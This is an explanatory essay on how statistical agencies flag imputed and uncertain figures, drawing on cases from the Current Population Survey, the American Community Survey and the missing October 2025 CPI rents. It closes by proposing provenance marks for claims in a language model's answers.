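W is the average of the squared standard errors from the individual copies, and measures the usual uncertainty from interviewing only a sample. B is the variance of the m estimates around their average, and measures the uncertainty from not knowing the missing answers. The extra B/m is there because a small number of copies gives only a rough average.

Suppose five copies of a survey give average weekly wages of $990, $1,004, $1,012, $996 and $998, each with a standard error of $10:

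- The combined estimate is the average of the five, $1,000.
- W is 10², or 100.
- The five estimates differ from $1,000 by −10, 4, 12, −4 and −2. The squares add up to 280, and dividing by m − 1 = 4 gives B = 70.
- T is 100 + 1.2 × 70 = 184, so the standard error is about $13.60.

An analyst with only the first copy would report $990 with a standard error of $10. The formula with m = 1 gives a variance of 100 + 2 × 70 = 240, so the standard error should be about $15.50. The analyst's 95 percent interval would be $990 plus or minus $19.60, but intervals calculated this way would contain the true average only about 79 percent of the time. The analyst can't discover this from the single copy, because calculating B requires more than one estimate.

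Hokayem and colleagues note that the hot deck used in the annual income supplement of the Current Population Survey imputes each missing value once and therefore understates standard errors. They tested a replacement that predicts each missing item from all the others and repeats the process several times, using the latest values for each prediction. They also draw a new random sample from the original data before fitting each model, so that the differences between the imputed copies of the dataset also reflect uncertainty in the model's coefficients.

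Because flags identify the wages the bureau imputed, an outside researcher can delete those values and impute them again several times, this time with union membership in the model. That would deal with both match bias and false precision.

Multiple imputation measures only the uncertainty within the chosen model. In 2005 the migration rate was 0.66 points higher with the hot-deck answers than without them. Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl report an ordinary standard error for the rate of only about 0.05 points, for 2010. Repeating that hot deck five times would not have revealed the error, since all five copies would have contained too many interstate moves. Rubin therefore recommends imputing under several models. For example, an agency could make two imputations with the ordinary hot deck and two more that add 10 percent to each donor's income. If the conclusion changes between the two pairs,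 it depends on an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

### Why dropping the marked values can also mislead

The simplest use of a flag is to delete every value that has one. This worked for interstate migration, but partly by luck. People who didn't answer the migration questions were older than those who did, less likely to be white and less likely to own their homes. Older people and nonwhite people tend to move less, while people who don't own their homes tend to move more, so the differences roughly cancelled out. Kaplan recommends ignoring the imputed answers in this case, but says that imputing is better than dropping people in almost all circumstances.

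Earnings are a harder case because whether people report their earnings depends on how much they earn. *Trouble in the Tails* links the annual supplement for 2006 to 2011 to Social Security earnings records, which cover people whether or not they answered the survey. Among men, about 27 percent of the lowest-earning tenth didn't report their earnings, compared with about 18 percent of those somewhat above the middle and 32 percent of the top 1 percent. Deleting the imputed values therefore removes too many people from both ends of the earnings distribution.

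Dropping nonrespondents has little effect on estimates of average pay. Predictions based only on people who answered were 1.4 percent too high for men and 0.8 percent too high for women. The effect is large at the extremes, however. Among full-time workers at the 99th percentile of pay, dropping nonrespondents understated the gap between men and women by about 0.1 log points, nearly a quarter of the overall gap.

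A common remedy is to drop the imputed values and reweight the remaining ones. If 80 percent of one group answered and 50 percent of another, each respondent in the first group counts as 1.25 people and each in the second as 2. This restores the balance between groups, but it assumes that people who didn't answer resemble those in the same group who did. The assumption fails if, for example, lawyers who had an exceptionally good year refuse to answer while others of the same age and education respond.

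*Trouble in the Tails* also tests a selection model, which estimates how response depends on earnings. Such a model needs a variable that affects whether people answer but is unrelated to what they earn. The interview method serves as this variable, since the survey interviews people in person in their first and fifth months and by telephone in the others. More people answer the earnings questions in person, so comparing the months gives some information about the people who refuse on the telephone.

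The table compares these methods on two measures of inequality. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everybody earns the same, to 1, when one person earns everything. The 90–10 ratio divides earnings at the 90th percentile by earnings at the 10th. The benchmark uses people's survey answers and, where possible, Social Security records for those who didn't answer.

| Method | Gini coefficient | 90–10 ratio |
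|---|---|---|
| Keep the imputed earnings | 0.461 | 10.10 |
| Drop them and reweight | 0.464 | 10.23 |
| Drop them and use the selection model | 0.482 | 10.52 |
| Benchmark | 0.477 | 11.04 |

Reweighting barely improves on keeping the imputed values. The selection model does better, although it slightly overestimates the Gini coefficient and makes up less than half of the shortfall in the 90–10 ratio. Dropping the imputed earnings without adjustment understates inequality and gives a lower estimate than keeping them. An analyst studying the union wage gap should therefore drop the imputed wages, but one measuring overall inequality with the same file would do better to keep them than to drop them without adjustment. An agency can't make that choice for both analysts in advance, but it can flag the imputed values so that each can decide.

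The survey answers alone can't show which assumption about nonrespondents is right, because different assumptions can fit them equally well. In Rubin's example, only 500 people in a population of 1,000 respond, and their answers look like the upper half of a bell curve. If the other 500 are similar, the population average is the average of the answers, but if the whole population follows a bell curve and everyone in the lower half refused, it is the lowest answer anyone gave.

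Deciding between them takes outside information. In *Addressing Nonresponse Bias in Household Surveys using Linked Administrative Data*, Rothbaum and Bee (2021) linked addresses to government records, including those of households that didn't respond, and adjusted the survey weights to match. They found that nonresponse had raised income estimates in the 2020 supplement by 2 to 3 percent and lowered the poverty rate by about 0.45 percentage points. They found no evidence of such bias in other years, so applying the 2020 correction to those years would have been wrong. An agency that has no linked records but knows some population totals can require its imputations to give plausible estimates of those totals. Xu and Reiter (2024) develop this approach further in *Multiple Imputation for Nonresponse in Complex Surveys Using Design Weights*.

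More detailed flags can also help, because imputation methods err in different directions and a flag that marks values only as "imputed" hides this. *Do Imputed Earnings Earn Their Keep?* (Chenevert, Klee and Wilkin, 2015) compared earnings in the 2008 panel of the Survey of Income and Program Participation with Social Security records. On average, the survey figure minus the recorded figure was about $1,900 a year higher for people with any imputed earnings than for people who reported everything. It was about $6,600 higher for people with an ordinary hot-deck value, but about $2,200 lower for people who gave no employment information and had none from the previous interview either.

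The ordinary allocation flags in that panel also missed some imputed values. When one member of a responding household gave no interview, the bureau imputed all of that person's answers and recorded this in a separate interview-status variable. An analyst who dropped only flagged values could have kept some of these people's imputed earnings. The bureau designed the 2014 panel so that the flags would identify every imputed value.

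## Whether users of official statistics heed the marks

City planners in the United States rely heavily on the American Community Survey to describe neighbourhoods, show how a town has changed and compete for grants. The Census Bureau publishes margins of error in the column next to its estimates, so planners don't have to work out the uncertainty themselves.

Many planners don't use the margins of error published with American Community Survey estimates. For *Navigating Statistical Uncertainty*, Jurjevich, Griffin and colleagues (2018) interviewed seven planners and surveyed 200. Many did not understand the uncertainty in the estimates, had trouble explaining it to others and avoided reporting margins of error. For an earlier report from the same project, *Supporting Planners' Work with Uncertain Demographic Data*, Griffin, Spielman and colleagues also looked at atlases, community profiles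 and other documents that planners had made public. Very few of the maps in them showed any uncertainty.

### Why planners leave out the margin of error

One planner explained the omission of margins of error to Griffin and colleagues by saying that grant funders "just want the number" and might lose confidence in an application that showed uncertainty. Funders, in this planner's account, compare applicants' figures and pick the better ones. Some planners believed, or had been told outright, that margins of error don't belong in a grant application. Better training wouldn't change this planner's behaviour, because a town that reports its margins risks losing the grant to a town that doesn't.

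Another planner mistakenly thought it was safe to compare two estimates from the survey because they would have "the same margin of error, more or less". *Confronting Statistical Uncertainty in Rural America* (Jurjevich, 2019) gives an example of how much the margins can differ. In one census tract (a neighbourhood of a few thousand people), 20 percent of children are poor, plus or minus 3 points. In another, the figure is 25 percent, plus or minus 15. The margin for the difference is the square root of 3² + 15², or about 15.3 points, so the second tract could easily have less child poverty than the first, even though its estimate is 5 points higher.

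The comparison would be unsafe even if the margins were equal. If both tracts had a margin of 3 points, the margin for the difference would be 4.2 points, because each separate sample adds its own error.

Fewer than half of the planners surveyed agreed that American Community Survey estimates are suitable for comparing places only if one considers the margins of error. A planner who checks the margins only when two places look close might reasonably have disagreed with such a strict statement. Still, the planners most commonly used the data for comparisons between places and over time.

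Planners who ignore the margins are partly following a habit formed with older data. Until 2000, they got the same kind of data from the long form of the census, which went to one household in six. The Census Bureau published no margins of error for it. The American Community Survey, which replaced the long form in 2005, reaches about one household in 40 each year. Planners who had learned to treat the old figures as counts were now using figures that looked the same but were much less precise. Jurjevich reports that officials expected the survey's sampling error to be 33 percent higher than the long form's, but it turned out to be roughly 75 percent higher.

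The planners are also right that funders mostly want the number. Jurjevich describes a town of 2,000 people in Lake County, Oregon, with a median household income of $35,900, plus or minus $3,500. A typical programme with a limit of $35,000 would reject the town, although its true median may well be below the limit. Jurjevich calls the chances that the town does or doesn't qualify roughly equal. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that it qualifies is closer to one in three, which is still high for a decision the programme treats as settled.

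A town in this position can pay a consultant to run its own income survey and challenge the estimate. Some programmes reimburse the cost, but many towns don't know that or can't spare the time, and some towns delay or abandon their projects.

Jurjevich cites a 2015 study by Nesse and Rahe, who found that most of the federal agencies they studied recognized the sampling error but left it out of their rules because the added complexity seemed to bring little benefit. The agencies' reasoning has some merit, because a margin of error doesn't settle whether a borderline town should qualify. If a programme accepted every town whose interval reached below $35,000, it would also accept one with an estimate of $38,000 and the same margin, and the rule would most benefit towns with the least reliable data.

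### Most wage research keeps the imputed earners

Labour economists have more statistical training than most planners, and their journals have covered the effect of imputed wages on estimates such as the union wage gap for two decades. Even so, Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues state in *Using Matched Household and Administrative Data to Measure Response Bias in Earnings* that most research on earnings differences includes workers whose earnings the Census Bureau imputed. They give no figure for "most", so this is their expert judgement rather than a count of papers.

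Bollinger and colleagues describe match bias as easy to remove, for the most part. The usual remedies, from dropping the imputed earners to imputing their earnings again, give very similar results. So difficulty can't be the reason users disregard the marks.

A likelier reason is that using the flags is an extra, optional step. Official statistics include imputed earners, so researchers who drop them cannot reproduce the published averages. Some researchers also have good reason to keep them, since deleting imputed earnings without any adjustment makes estimates of overall inequality worse. A count of papers that keep imputed values would therefore overstate how many researchers ignored the flags.

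### Experiments with ranges and verbal warnings

Agencies and journalists sometimes worry that people who see a mark of uncertainty will stop believing the figure or the agency. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens in five experiments with 5,780 people.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the estimate with a warning that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range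 and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance.

Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled their four online experiments. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, so 0.5 means a shift of half the usual spread between people's answers.

| Compared with the estimate alone | Estimate with numeric range | Estimate with verbal warning |
|---|---|---|
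| Perceived uncertainty of the number | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Both marks made people see the number as less certain. The verbal warning had about twice the effect of the range on perceived uncertainty, but nearly four times the effect on trust in the number. One plausible reason is that readers given "1,413,000 to 1,555,000" can see that the estimate is probably within 5 percent of the truth, while readers told "somewhat higher or lower" have to guess how far off it might be.

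The second experiment complicates that explanation. It halved or doubled the width of the range, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". Neither change significantly affected how uncertain people thought the number was. They seem to have noticed the range but not its width. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people without further context can't tell whether a range is wide or narrow, which is reasonable, since few readers know how large the margin on an unemployment figure usually is.

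The way the uncertainty was written affected trust more than the width of the range did. The third experiment used a mock news article about a fall in unemployment of 116,000, a very uncertain estimate with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. When the article gave the estimate followed by this range, trust in the number hardly changed. When it gave the same information as "116,000 (±99,000)", trust fell by about half a point on the seven-point scale. This difference may not be reliable, because neither format reduced trust significantly in the fourth experiment, which was on migration to the UK. People's attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted the migration figure, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

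In the third experiment, adding the word "estimated" to the figure had no detectable effect on how uncertain people thought the number was, and adding "around" had none in the fourth. The result for "estimated" bears most directly on agencies' codes, because the SDMX code E gives the same information in a single letter, usually in a table where readers must look up its meaning. Van der Bles and colleagues didn't test codes, but it would be surprising if an E had more effect than the word.

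The last experiment used an article on the live BBC News website on 15 October 2019, which reported that UK unemployment had unexpectedly risen from 3.8 to 3.9 percent. Readers saw, at random, "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and 1,531 of them answered a few questions. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain, by 0.19 standard deviations. "Estimated" on its own again made no significant difference. Neither version reduced trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

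These experiments measured perception and trust, not decisions. The BBC article reported that unemployment had risen by 0.1 points, with a range wide enough to include no rise. A reader who heeded the mark would have doubted that unemployment had gone up. But the questions covered how certain and how trustworthy the figure was, so a reader could rate it as slightly uncertain and still believe that unemployment had risen.

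Studies of this kind can also treat a sensible reaction as a drawback. ASU News' *Showing uncertainty should build trust* (2026) reports on research in which people rated maps with and without their uncertainty shown. When the uncertainty was shown, people rated the maps as much less accurate and error-free, but their ratings of fairness and honesty barely changed. Srivastava, one of the researchers, concludes that "there's no reward for including it". That follows if the aim is to keep people's trust, but a map with large errors is less accurate than it looks, and people who lower their rating when they see the uncertainty have understood the map better.

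An experiment with 55 urban planners measured whether showing uncertainty on maps changed their decisions. Griffin, Spielman and colleagues, in *Does the inclusion of mapped estimates of attribute uncertainty for demographic estimates...*, asked them to draw an area of adjoining census tracts in which the share of households in poverty reached a set threshold. The maps showed the uncertainty of each tract's estimate with either traffic-light colours or sketchy lines. Adding the uncertainty changed the areas that planners chose, more often when they didn't know the place.

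So planners who skip a column of margins of error in a table may still act on the same information when a map shows it. The second finding may mean that planners sensibly relied on local knowledge where they had some, or that familiarity made them overconfident. The changed decisions were also not necessarily better, and checking would require the tracts' true poverty rates.

### The missing October in the US consumer price index

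The US consumer price index is a recent case with much more at stake. Investors and the Federal Reserve follow it closely, and many wage agreements and pension plans use it to adjust payments. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the index, collected no survey data for October 2025 because the federal government was shut down from 1 October to 12 November. When its staff returned, they collected prices for November only. The bureau's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that going back for October's prices would have been costly and possibly inaccurate, since the surveys don't rely on people's memory of past prices.

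The bureau still needed October values, because it calculates each month's index from the month before. When a price is missing, the bureau assumes that it moved as the prices of similar items collected that month did. If there are none, its program carries forward the last price collected. The surveys had no October prices, so the program carried forward everything. The last prices were from September for most goods and services and from April for rents.

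The reason is that rents change slowly, so the bureau divides its sample of homes into six panels and surveys each one every six months. The panel due in October had last answered in April. Each month the bureau takes the rise in one panel's rents over six months and converts it to a monthly rate by taking the sixth root:

index this month = index last month × (rents now ÷ rents six months ago)^(1/6)

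The missing panel affected the rent index as follows:

1. In September 2025 the index stood at 438.212.
2. For October, the program divided April's rents by April's rents, which gives 1. The index stayed at 438.212, as though rents across the country had stopped rising for a month.
3. In November a different panel answered. Its rents implied a normal monthly rise of 0.24 percent, and the index went up to 439.275. That monthly rise was right, but it started from a level that was too low. The same was true every month until March 2026.
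4. In April 2026 the bureau surveyed the missing panel again. The formula still used a sixth root, but the rise now covered 12 months instead of six. The index rose 0.49 percent in one month, which brought it back to the right level.

The bureau knew that a month without any rise in rents was unlikely, but it gives several reasons for keeping the method that produced one. A last-minute change might have looked like manipulation of the data, the bureau's computer systems were built for the existing procedure, and a new method would have needed public consultation. These are strong reasons for an agency whose figures move markets, but they have no bearing on whether to mark the figures the method affected.

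In May 2026, Mark Bowman and Craig Brown of the Bureau of Labor Statistics published results for four other ways to fill the gap, one of them in two versions. The simplest used the index changes in neighbouring months, and the others used the missing panel's history. The table shows the effect on owners' equivalent rent, the estimated cost of housing for people who own their homes, which makes up about a quarter of the index. The lowest alternative estimate comes from averaging the changes in September and November, and the highest comes from using the panel's history and adjusting for the ageing of the buildings.

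| 12 months to | Published | Lowest alternative | Highest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3.76% | 3.76% | 3.76% |
| November 2025 | 3.35% | 3.63% | 3.96% |
| January 2026 | 3.26% | 3.54% | 3.86% |
| March 2026 | 3.09% | 3.37% | 3.69% |
| April 2026 | 3.29% | 3.29% | 3.28% |

From October to March, the carried-forward rents made this 12-month rate 0.28 to 0.61 points lower than under the alternatives. For tenants' rents, the gap was 0.25 to 0.55 points.

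The lower end of the range looks more realistic in hindsight. Under the highest alternative, owners' equivalent rent would have had to fall by about 0.13 percent in April 2026 to reach the level the bureau measured, after rising every previous month. The lowest alternative implies a rise of 0.20 percent, which is close to the normal pace. The question can't be settled because nobody recorded the October rents.

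### Which of the figures carried a mark

The Bureau of Labor Statistics marked the missing month clearly. Its tables show a dash for October 2025, and its web pages add the footnote "Data unavailable due to the 2025 lapse in appropriations." It issued no October news release. Its *Consumer Price Index* (2025) for November has a box about the shutdown, which has only a note that the bureau did not collect the data and a link to a page that explains the carried-forward rents.

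The dash stood in for values that the bureau had and used. It built the November index on the carried-forward October prices. For annual averages, it left October out and used the other 11 months. When it recalculated seasonal adjustments, it filled in October for most series with the average of September and November. Each choice is defensible, but a reader who sees only a dash would not guess that the bureau had treated the month in three ways.

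The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not mark the figures that the imputation distorted. In the November release, the main table gives 12-month inflation as 3.0 percent for rent and 3.4 percent for owners' equivalent rent, with no note that both depend on a month of copied rents. The footnote on the row for owners' equivalent rent gives only the base date of the index. In the January edition of the Bureau's *Consumer Price Index* (2026), the notes cover only the missing monthly values, not the 12-month rates, which were then 2.8 and 3.3 percent.

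The correction was also unmarked. The April edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) reports that both rent measures rose 0.5 percent that month, but its text doesn't mention that this made up for October. Prices excluding food and energy rose 0.4 percent, after rising 0.2 percent in each of the two previous months. If rents would normally have risen about half as much in April, the catch-up added roughly 0.1 percentage points to that increase, or about half of the apparent acceleration in inflation.

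An "estimated" flag would have covered the gap if it had appeared beside the 12-month rates from November to March for the two rent measures and the totals that include them. For earnings in the Survey of Income and Program Participation, the Census Bureau marks a total as imputed if any part of it is imputed. That rule would have required a flag here.

### Who noticed

Specialists noticed the problem immediately, and some anticipated it. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned that the coming price data "may be distorted by very technical factors", according to the Canadian bank RBC. After the November release, John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimated that the distortions had lowered the inflation reading "probably by a tenth" of a percentage point or so, The Spokesman-Review reported.

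Williams's estimate was good. Tenants' rents make up 7.8 percent of the index and owners' equivalent rent 26.2 percent. Multiplying these weights by the gaps that Bowman and Brown later calculated gives an effect on 12-month inflation of 0.09 percentage points for the lowest alternative and 0.20 for the highest. Williams had arrived at about the lower figure five months before the bureau published its analysis.

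Coverage on the day of the release also kept the caveat, at least in the specialist and business press. Fortune (2025) quoted Diane Swonk, chief economist at the accounting firm KPMG, who called the result "a wacky number" and identified the carried-forward housing costs as the cause. Bloomberg Law's *US Core CPI Eases to Four-Year Low in Shutdown-Hit Report* (2025) put the shutdown in the headline and called the report "muddled" in its first sentence.

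Keeping the caveat attached to the figures became harder as the months passed. In April 2026 a commentary in MHL News, a trade publication, noted that owners' equivalent rent inflation had continued to decline gradually, from 3.2 percent to 3.1, and forecast a further slowdown. A few lines later it predicted that core inflation would rise sharply in April because the artificially low October reading would drop out. So its author understood the problem but quoted the affected rate without a warning.

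The decline from 3.2 to 3.1 percent was real, since the rate fell by about the same amount under every alternative. Comparing March with September, the last figure before the shutdown, would have been misleading. The published rate fell by 0.67 points over that period, but it would have fallen by only 0.39 points under the lowest alternative, so carried-forward rents explain at least two fifths of the apparent slowdown. In April the published rate rose by 0.2 points, while under the lowest alternative it continued to fall.

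Forecasters at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland had to act on the missing data because their model predicts inflation from recent monthly rates, and the November release had none for October or November for most series. The Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) describes how they generated substitutes. Users have to deal with a dash because a program can't do arithmetic with it, whereas the same program will accept an unmarked 3.1 percent.

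### A mark with no known size of error

The bureau also publishes a monthly breakdown of how it fills gaps in its survey of goods and services. If it can't get the price of a pair of children's shoes in Denver, it uses other prices it collected for children's shoes there, which is called home-cell imputation. If there aren't any, it uses different-cell imputation. Apollo's *Significant increase in the share of alternate estimation in the CPI* (2025), a chart from an investment firm, defines this as using prices for the same item in other areas or for related items in the same area. The bureau's third method is to carry forward the previous month's price, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Imputation* explains.

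During 2025 the bureau more often had to use distant substitutes for missing prices. According to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025), different-cell imputation rose from 9 percent of imputed prices in February to 32 percent in July and 36 percent in August, the highest since at least 2019. The increase added to concerns about the agency's ability to produce reliable figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent* shows that the share stayed high, at 34 percent in November 2025 and between 37 and 40 percent in every month from December 2025 to October 2026.

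These percentages are shares of the imputed prices, not of all prices, so 38 percent does not mean that the bureau borrowed more than a third of the index from other places or products. They show how the bureau filled the gaps but don't measure how wrong the results are. If shoe prices rise at the same rate in Denver and Phoenix, filling a gap in Denver's data with Phoenix's rate introduces no error. People took a mark of origin as a warning about reliability, which may be justified, but they can't tell from the table alone how much to adjust the inflation rate, or in which direction.

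The table also has only dashes for October 2025, when the survey prices were all carried forward. In every other month shown, carried-forward prices are 0 percent of the total.

### When users take notice

The people who corrected the inflation rate for themselves had both expertise and strong reasons to get it right. A central banker who mistakes a gap in the data for falling inflation may set the wrong interest rate. The planner with the grant application had the opposite incentive. The wage researchers show that expertise is not enough when authors face no consequences for ignoring the flags.

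Users were also more likely to heed prominent marks. The dash for October was hard to miss, and planners who saw uncertainty on their maps changed their decisions, but the word "estimated" was easy to overlook, even in the middle of a sentence. It also mattered whether users could quantify the error. Williams could subtract a tenth of a point and keep using the index, but nobody could make a similar correction from the share of different-cell imputation.

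The conditions tend to occur together, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Federal Reserve officials, for example, had the expertise, the incentive, an obvious gap in the data and a rough estimate of the error's size. Only the experiments varied one thing at a time, and of those, only the planners' mapping task measured what people did.

Some marks affect decisions even if the reader ignores them. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development calculates income limits for its housing programmes with a formula that gives less weight to local estimates with large margins of error, so officials who apply the limits never have to look at the margins. Jurjevich reports that in March 2018 Congress also required the department to identify places where the income data used to decide eligibility had a margin of error of 20 percent or more. The department responded by publishing the margins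 for every place and every block group, the small areas that make up a census tract. A town like the one in Lake County can cite these margins as evidence, although the rule that rejects the town stays the same.

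## Which marks would fit the claims of a language model

An agency attaches its codes to the cells of a table, and each cell holds one figure. A chatbot replies in sentences, so somebody has to decide what the sentences claim before marking them. Suppose a user asks how household income has changed in Alder County, an invented place, and an AI system replies:

1. The median household income in Alder County was $79,500 in 2025.
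2. After inflation, that is 6 percent more than in 2019, when it was $60,000.
3. In 2020 the median was $62,000.
4. Incomes rose mainly because a battery factory opened there in 2021.
5. If the trend continues, the median will reach $89,250 in 2028.

The system had opened two pages. One lists the county's median income, from a household survey, for every year from 2019 to 2025 except 2020. The other shows that national consumer prices rose 25 percent between 2019 and 2025. Neither page mentions a factory.

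To adjust for inflation, the system multiplied $60,000 by 1.25 to get $75,000, and $79,500 is 6 percent more than that. For 2020, it averaged the medians for 2019 and 2021, $60,000 and $64,000. For 2028, it added three more years of the average rise since 2019, which was $3,250 a year.

### Seven claims in five sentences

| Claim | Where it came from | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The median was $79,500 in 2025 | Survey page | Reported |
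| The median was $60,000 in 2019 | Survey page | Reported |
| The median rose 6 percent after inflation | Calculation from both pages | Calculated |
| The median was $62,000 in 2020 | Average of the years on either side | Imputed |
| A battery factory opened in the county in 2021 | Training | Recalled |
| The factory was the main reason incomes rose | Training | Recalled |
| The median will reach $89,250 in 2028 | Extension of the trend | Forecast |

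The sentence about inflation contains one figure that the system copied and one that it calculated, so no single mark fits it. The sentence about the factory contains two claims, and one can be true without the other. The factory may have opened in 2021 without being the main reason incomes rose.

Some claims also need rewriting before anyone can check them. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a chatbot that answers a question about the musician George Harrison with "he was 25 years old". Only the earlier conversation makes clear that this means Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. Similarly, "that is 6 percent more" has to become a full statement comparing Alder County's median income in two named years.

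People split text into claims in broadly similar but not identical ways. For *VISTA* (2025), annotators corrected lists of claims that a program had extracted from chatbot replies. On average, 75 percent of the claims that appeared on at least one of two annotators' corrected lists appeared on both. Starting from the same extracted list probably raised that figure.

Marks on individual claims serve a different purpose from labels on a whole text or image. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output as artificially generated, in a form that software can detect. Pang and colleagues distinguish tracing a text to the model or person that wrote it from tracing its content to training data or retrieved documents. A watermark could show that a particular model wrote the Alder County answer, but it would apply equally to the survey figure and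 the factory.

### Categories that researchers have proposed for text

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, compare a statement with the page it cites and put it into one of three categories:

- Attributable: the page fully supports the statement.
- Extrapolatory: the page doesn't contain enough information to confirm the statement.
- Contradictory: the statement conflicts with the page.

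In one example from Yue and colleagues, Microsoft's New Bing, a search engine with a chatbot, put the average salary of an Amazon software engineer at $131,930 and cited a page on the jobs site Indeed that gave $132,147. They labelled the answer contradictory, although it was off by less than 0.2 percent. They would presumably have labelled "about $132,000" attributable, so a vaguer answer can get a better mark.

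Yue and colleagues check each statement against one page at a time, and suggest breaking more complex cases down into such checks. This method doesn't work for the claim of a 6 percent rise in Alder County, because the claim depends on both the survey page and the price page and would be extrapolatory against either one alone.

Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TROVE*, start from the other end. They trace each sentence of a text to the source sentences behind it, and label each of these links:

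- Quotation: the sentence copies all or part of the source sentence.
- Compression: the sentence paraphrases or summarises the source.
- Inference: the sentence follows logically from the source.
- Others: anything else, such as a sentence that negates or contradicts the source.

The labels belong to links, so one sentence can have several labels. The Alder County sentence about inflation would have a quotation link to the 2019 median and an inference link to the price page.

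Paraphrases are a borderline case in the scheme. Zhu and colleagues define them as compression, but their instructions for annotators list them under quotation. If the survey page has the line "Median household income, 2025: $79,500", the first sentence of the answer could go in either category.

The annotators' instructions also count "expansion", which can mean adding new details to the source, as a kind of inference. If the survey page had mentioned new manufacturing jobs and the system had written that a battery factory opened in 2021, an annotator could label that link an inference, but the claim would be extrapolatory under Yue and colleagues' definitions.

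Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) reuse the scheme in *GenProve*, where a model marks its answers as it writes them. They drop "others" as rare and poorly defined. Their checkers reject an inference that the cited sentences don't imply, but allow "reasonable commonsense inference". They accept "The dam releases water because of heavy rain" as a compression, because the source explains how the rain forced the release. So a statement about a cause isn't always an inference. If the survey page had attributed the rise in incomes to the factory, that claim would have been "reported".

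The "reported" mark in the Alder County table covers both quotations and summaries, because readers check both by opening the page. But a summary can lose a qualification that a quotation would have kept. If the survey page gives a margin of error and the answer leaves it out, the figure still counts as "reported", but Rashkin and colleagues tell annotators not to count an output as fully attributable if it omits important context.

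### How the categories correspond

An agency's code shows what the agency did to produce a figure, while the text categories show how well a finished statement fits a source. If a model recalls a claim from training and a retrieved page happens to support it, the claim is attributable even though it didn't come from the page. The table assumes that this hasn't happened and that annotators compare each claim with all the pages the system opened.

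| Mark | Closest agency category | Yue and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Observed value, or whatever flag the source gave the figure | Attributable | Quotation or compression |
| Calculated | No code of its own; the flag depends on the components | Attributable, if arithmetic is allowed | Inference |
| Inferred, in words | None | Attributable or extrapolatory, depending on the background knowledge allowed | Inference |
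| Imputed | Imputed value | Extrapolatory | No clear match |
| Forecast | Forecast | Extrapolatory | No clear match |
| Recalled | None | Extrapolatory | None |
| (Copied wrongly) | None; the agency would correct the figure | Contradictory | Others |

"Extrapolatory" covers the 2020 median, the claim about the factory and the forecast, but a reader should treat these quite differently. The reader can judge whether averaging two years is a sensible way to fill the gap in the median data and can wait to see whether the forecast comes true, but has to start a new search to check the claim about the factory.

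A recalled claim has no equivalent in agency statistics, because agencies don't publish figures whose source nobody can name. Even a hot-deck value comes from a particular donor. SDMX's code X marks a figure that arrived without a status, but it still implies a known sender. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model's parameters do not link back to the training data by default. The system can record that it found no page about the factory, but it has no record of the texts from which the model learned about the factory.

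"Reported" shows only how a figure got into the answer. If the survey's publisher had estimated the 2025 median from partial returns and flagged it E, the answer should carry that flag too. Otherwise the copied estimate would look like an observed value.

An unmarked claim causes the same problem as an empty status field in a table, which SDMX lets users read as "normal". If the system marks only the claims it identifies as recalled, an unmarked claim may be one that a page supports or one that the system failed to examine. One remedy is to mark every claim, using "unknown" for those that nobody has checked. This would put at least seven marks in the five sentences about Alder County. A version with fewer marks would leave a claim unmarked only if it has a link to the page that supports it.

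### Marking conclusions that depend on several claims

When an AI system combines claims, the result needs a mark too. Rashkin and colleagues treat an entire output as unattributable if any part of it is unsupported. The Census Bureau's rule for total income is just as strict. The equivalent rule for a conclusion is that it takes the weakest mark among the claims it depends on.

This requires an order from strong to weak. One reasonable order follows how much a reader can check:

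- Strength 4, reported: the reader can open the page.
- Strength 3, calculated: the reader can repeat the calculation.
- Strength 2, imputed, inferred or forecast: the reader can examine the assumptions but can't yet confirm the result.
- Strength 1, recalled: the reader has nothing to examine.

If the system draws a conclusion c from the claims p₁ to pₙ, and s stands for strength, the rule is

s(c) = min[s(step), s(p₁), …, s(pₙ)]

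Here s(step) is the strength of the reasoning itself, for example 3 for arithmetic and 2 for extending a trend.

Suppose the user asks how much the median income rose between 2020 and 2021. The system subtracts $62,000 from $64,000 and answers $2,000. Although the system calculated this answer, it is imputed because the 2020 figure is imputed. The median also rose by $2,000 from 2019 to 2020, but the two rises are equal only because the system filled in 2020 with the average of 2019 and 2021. A reader who saw the answer marked "calculated" instead of "imputed" might take the equal rises as evidence of steady growth.

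The rule also helps when the origin of a claim is unclear. The model may have learned in training that the factory was the main reason incomes rose, or it may have learned only that the factory opened and inferred the rest. The claim is marked "recalled" in both cases. If a separate argument supports the same conclusion, the stronger argument should determine the mark. A local newspaper article about the factory's opening would change the mark on that claim to "reported", whatever the model had learned in training.

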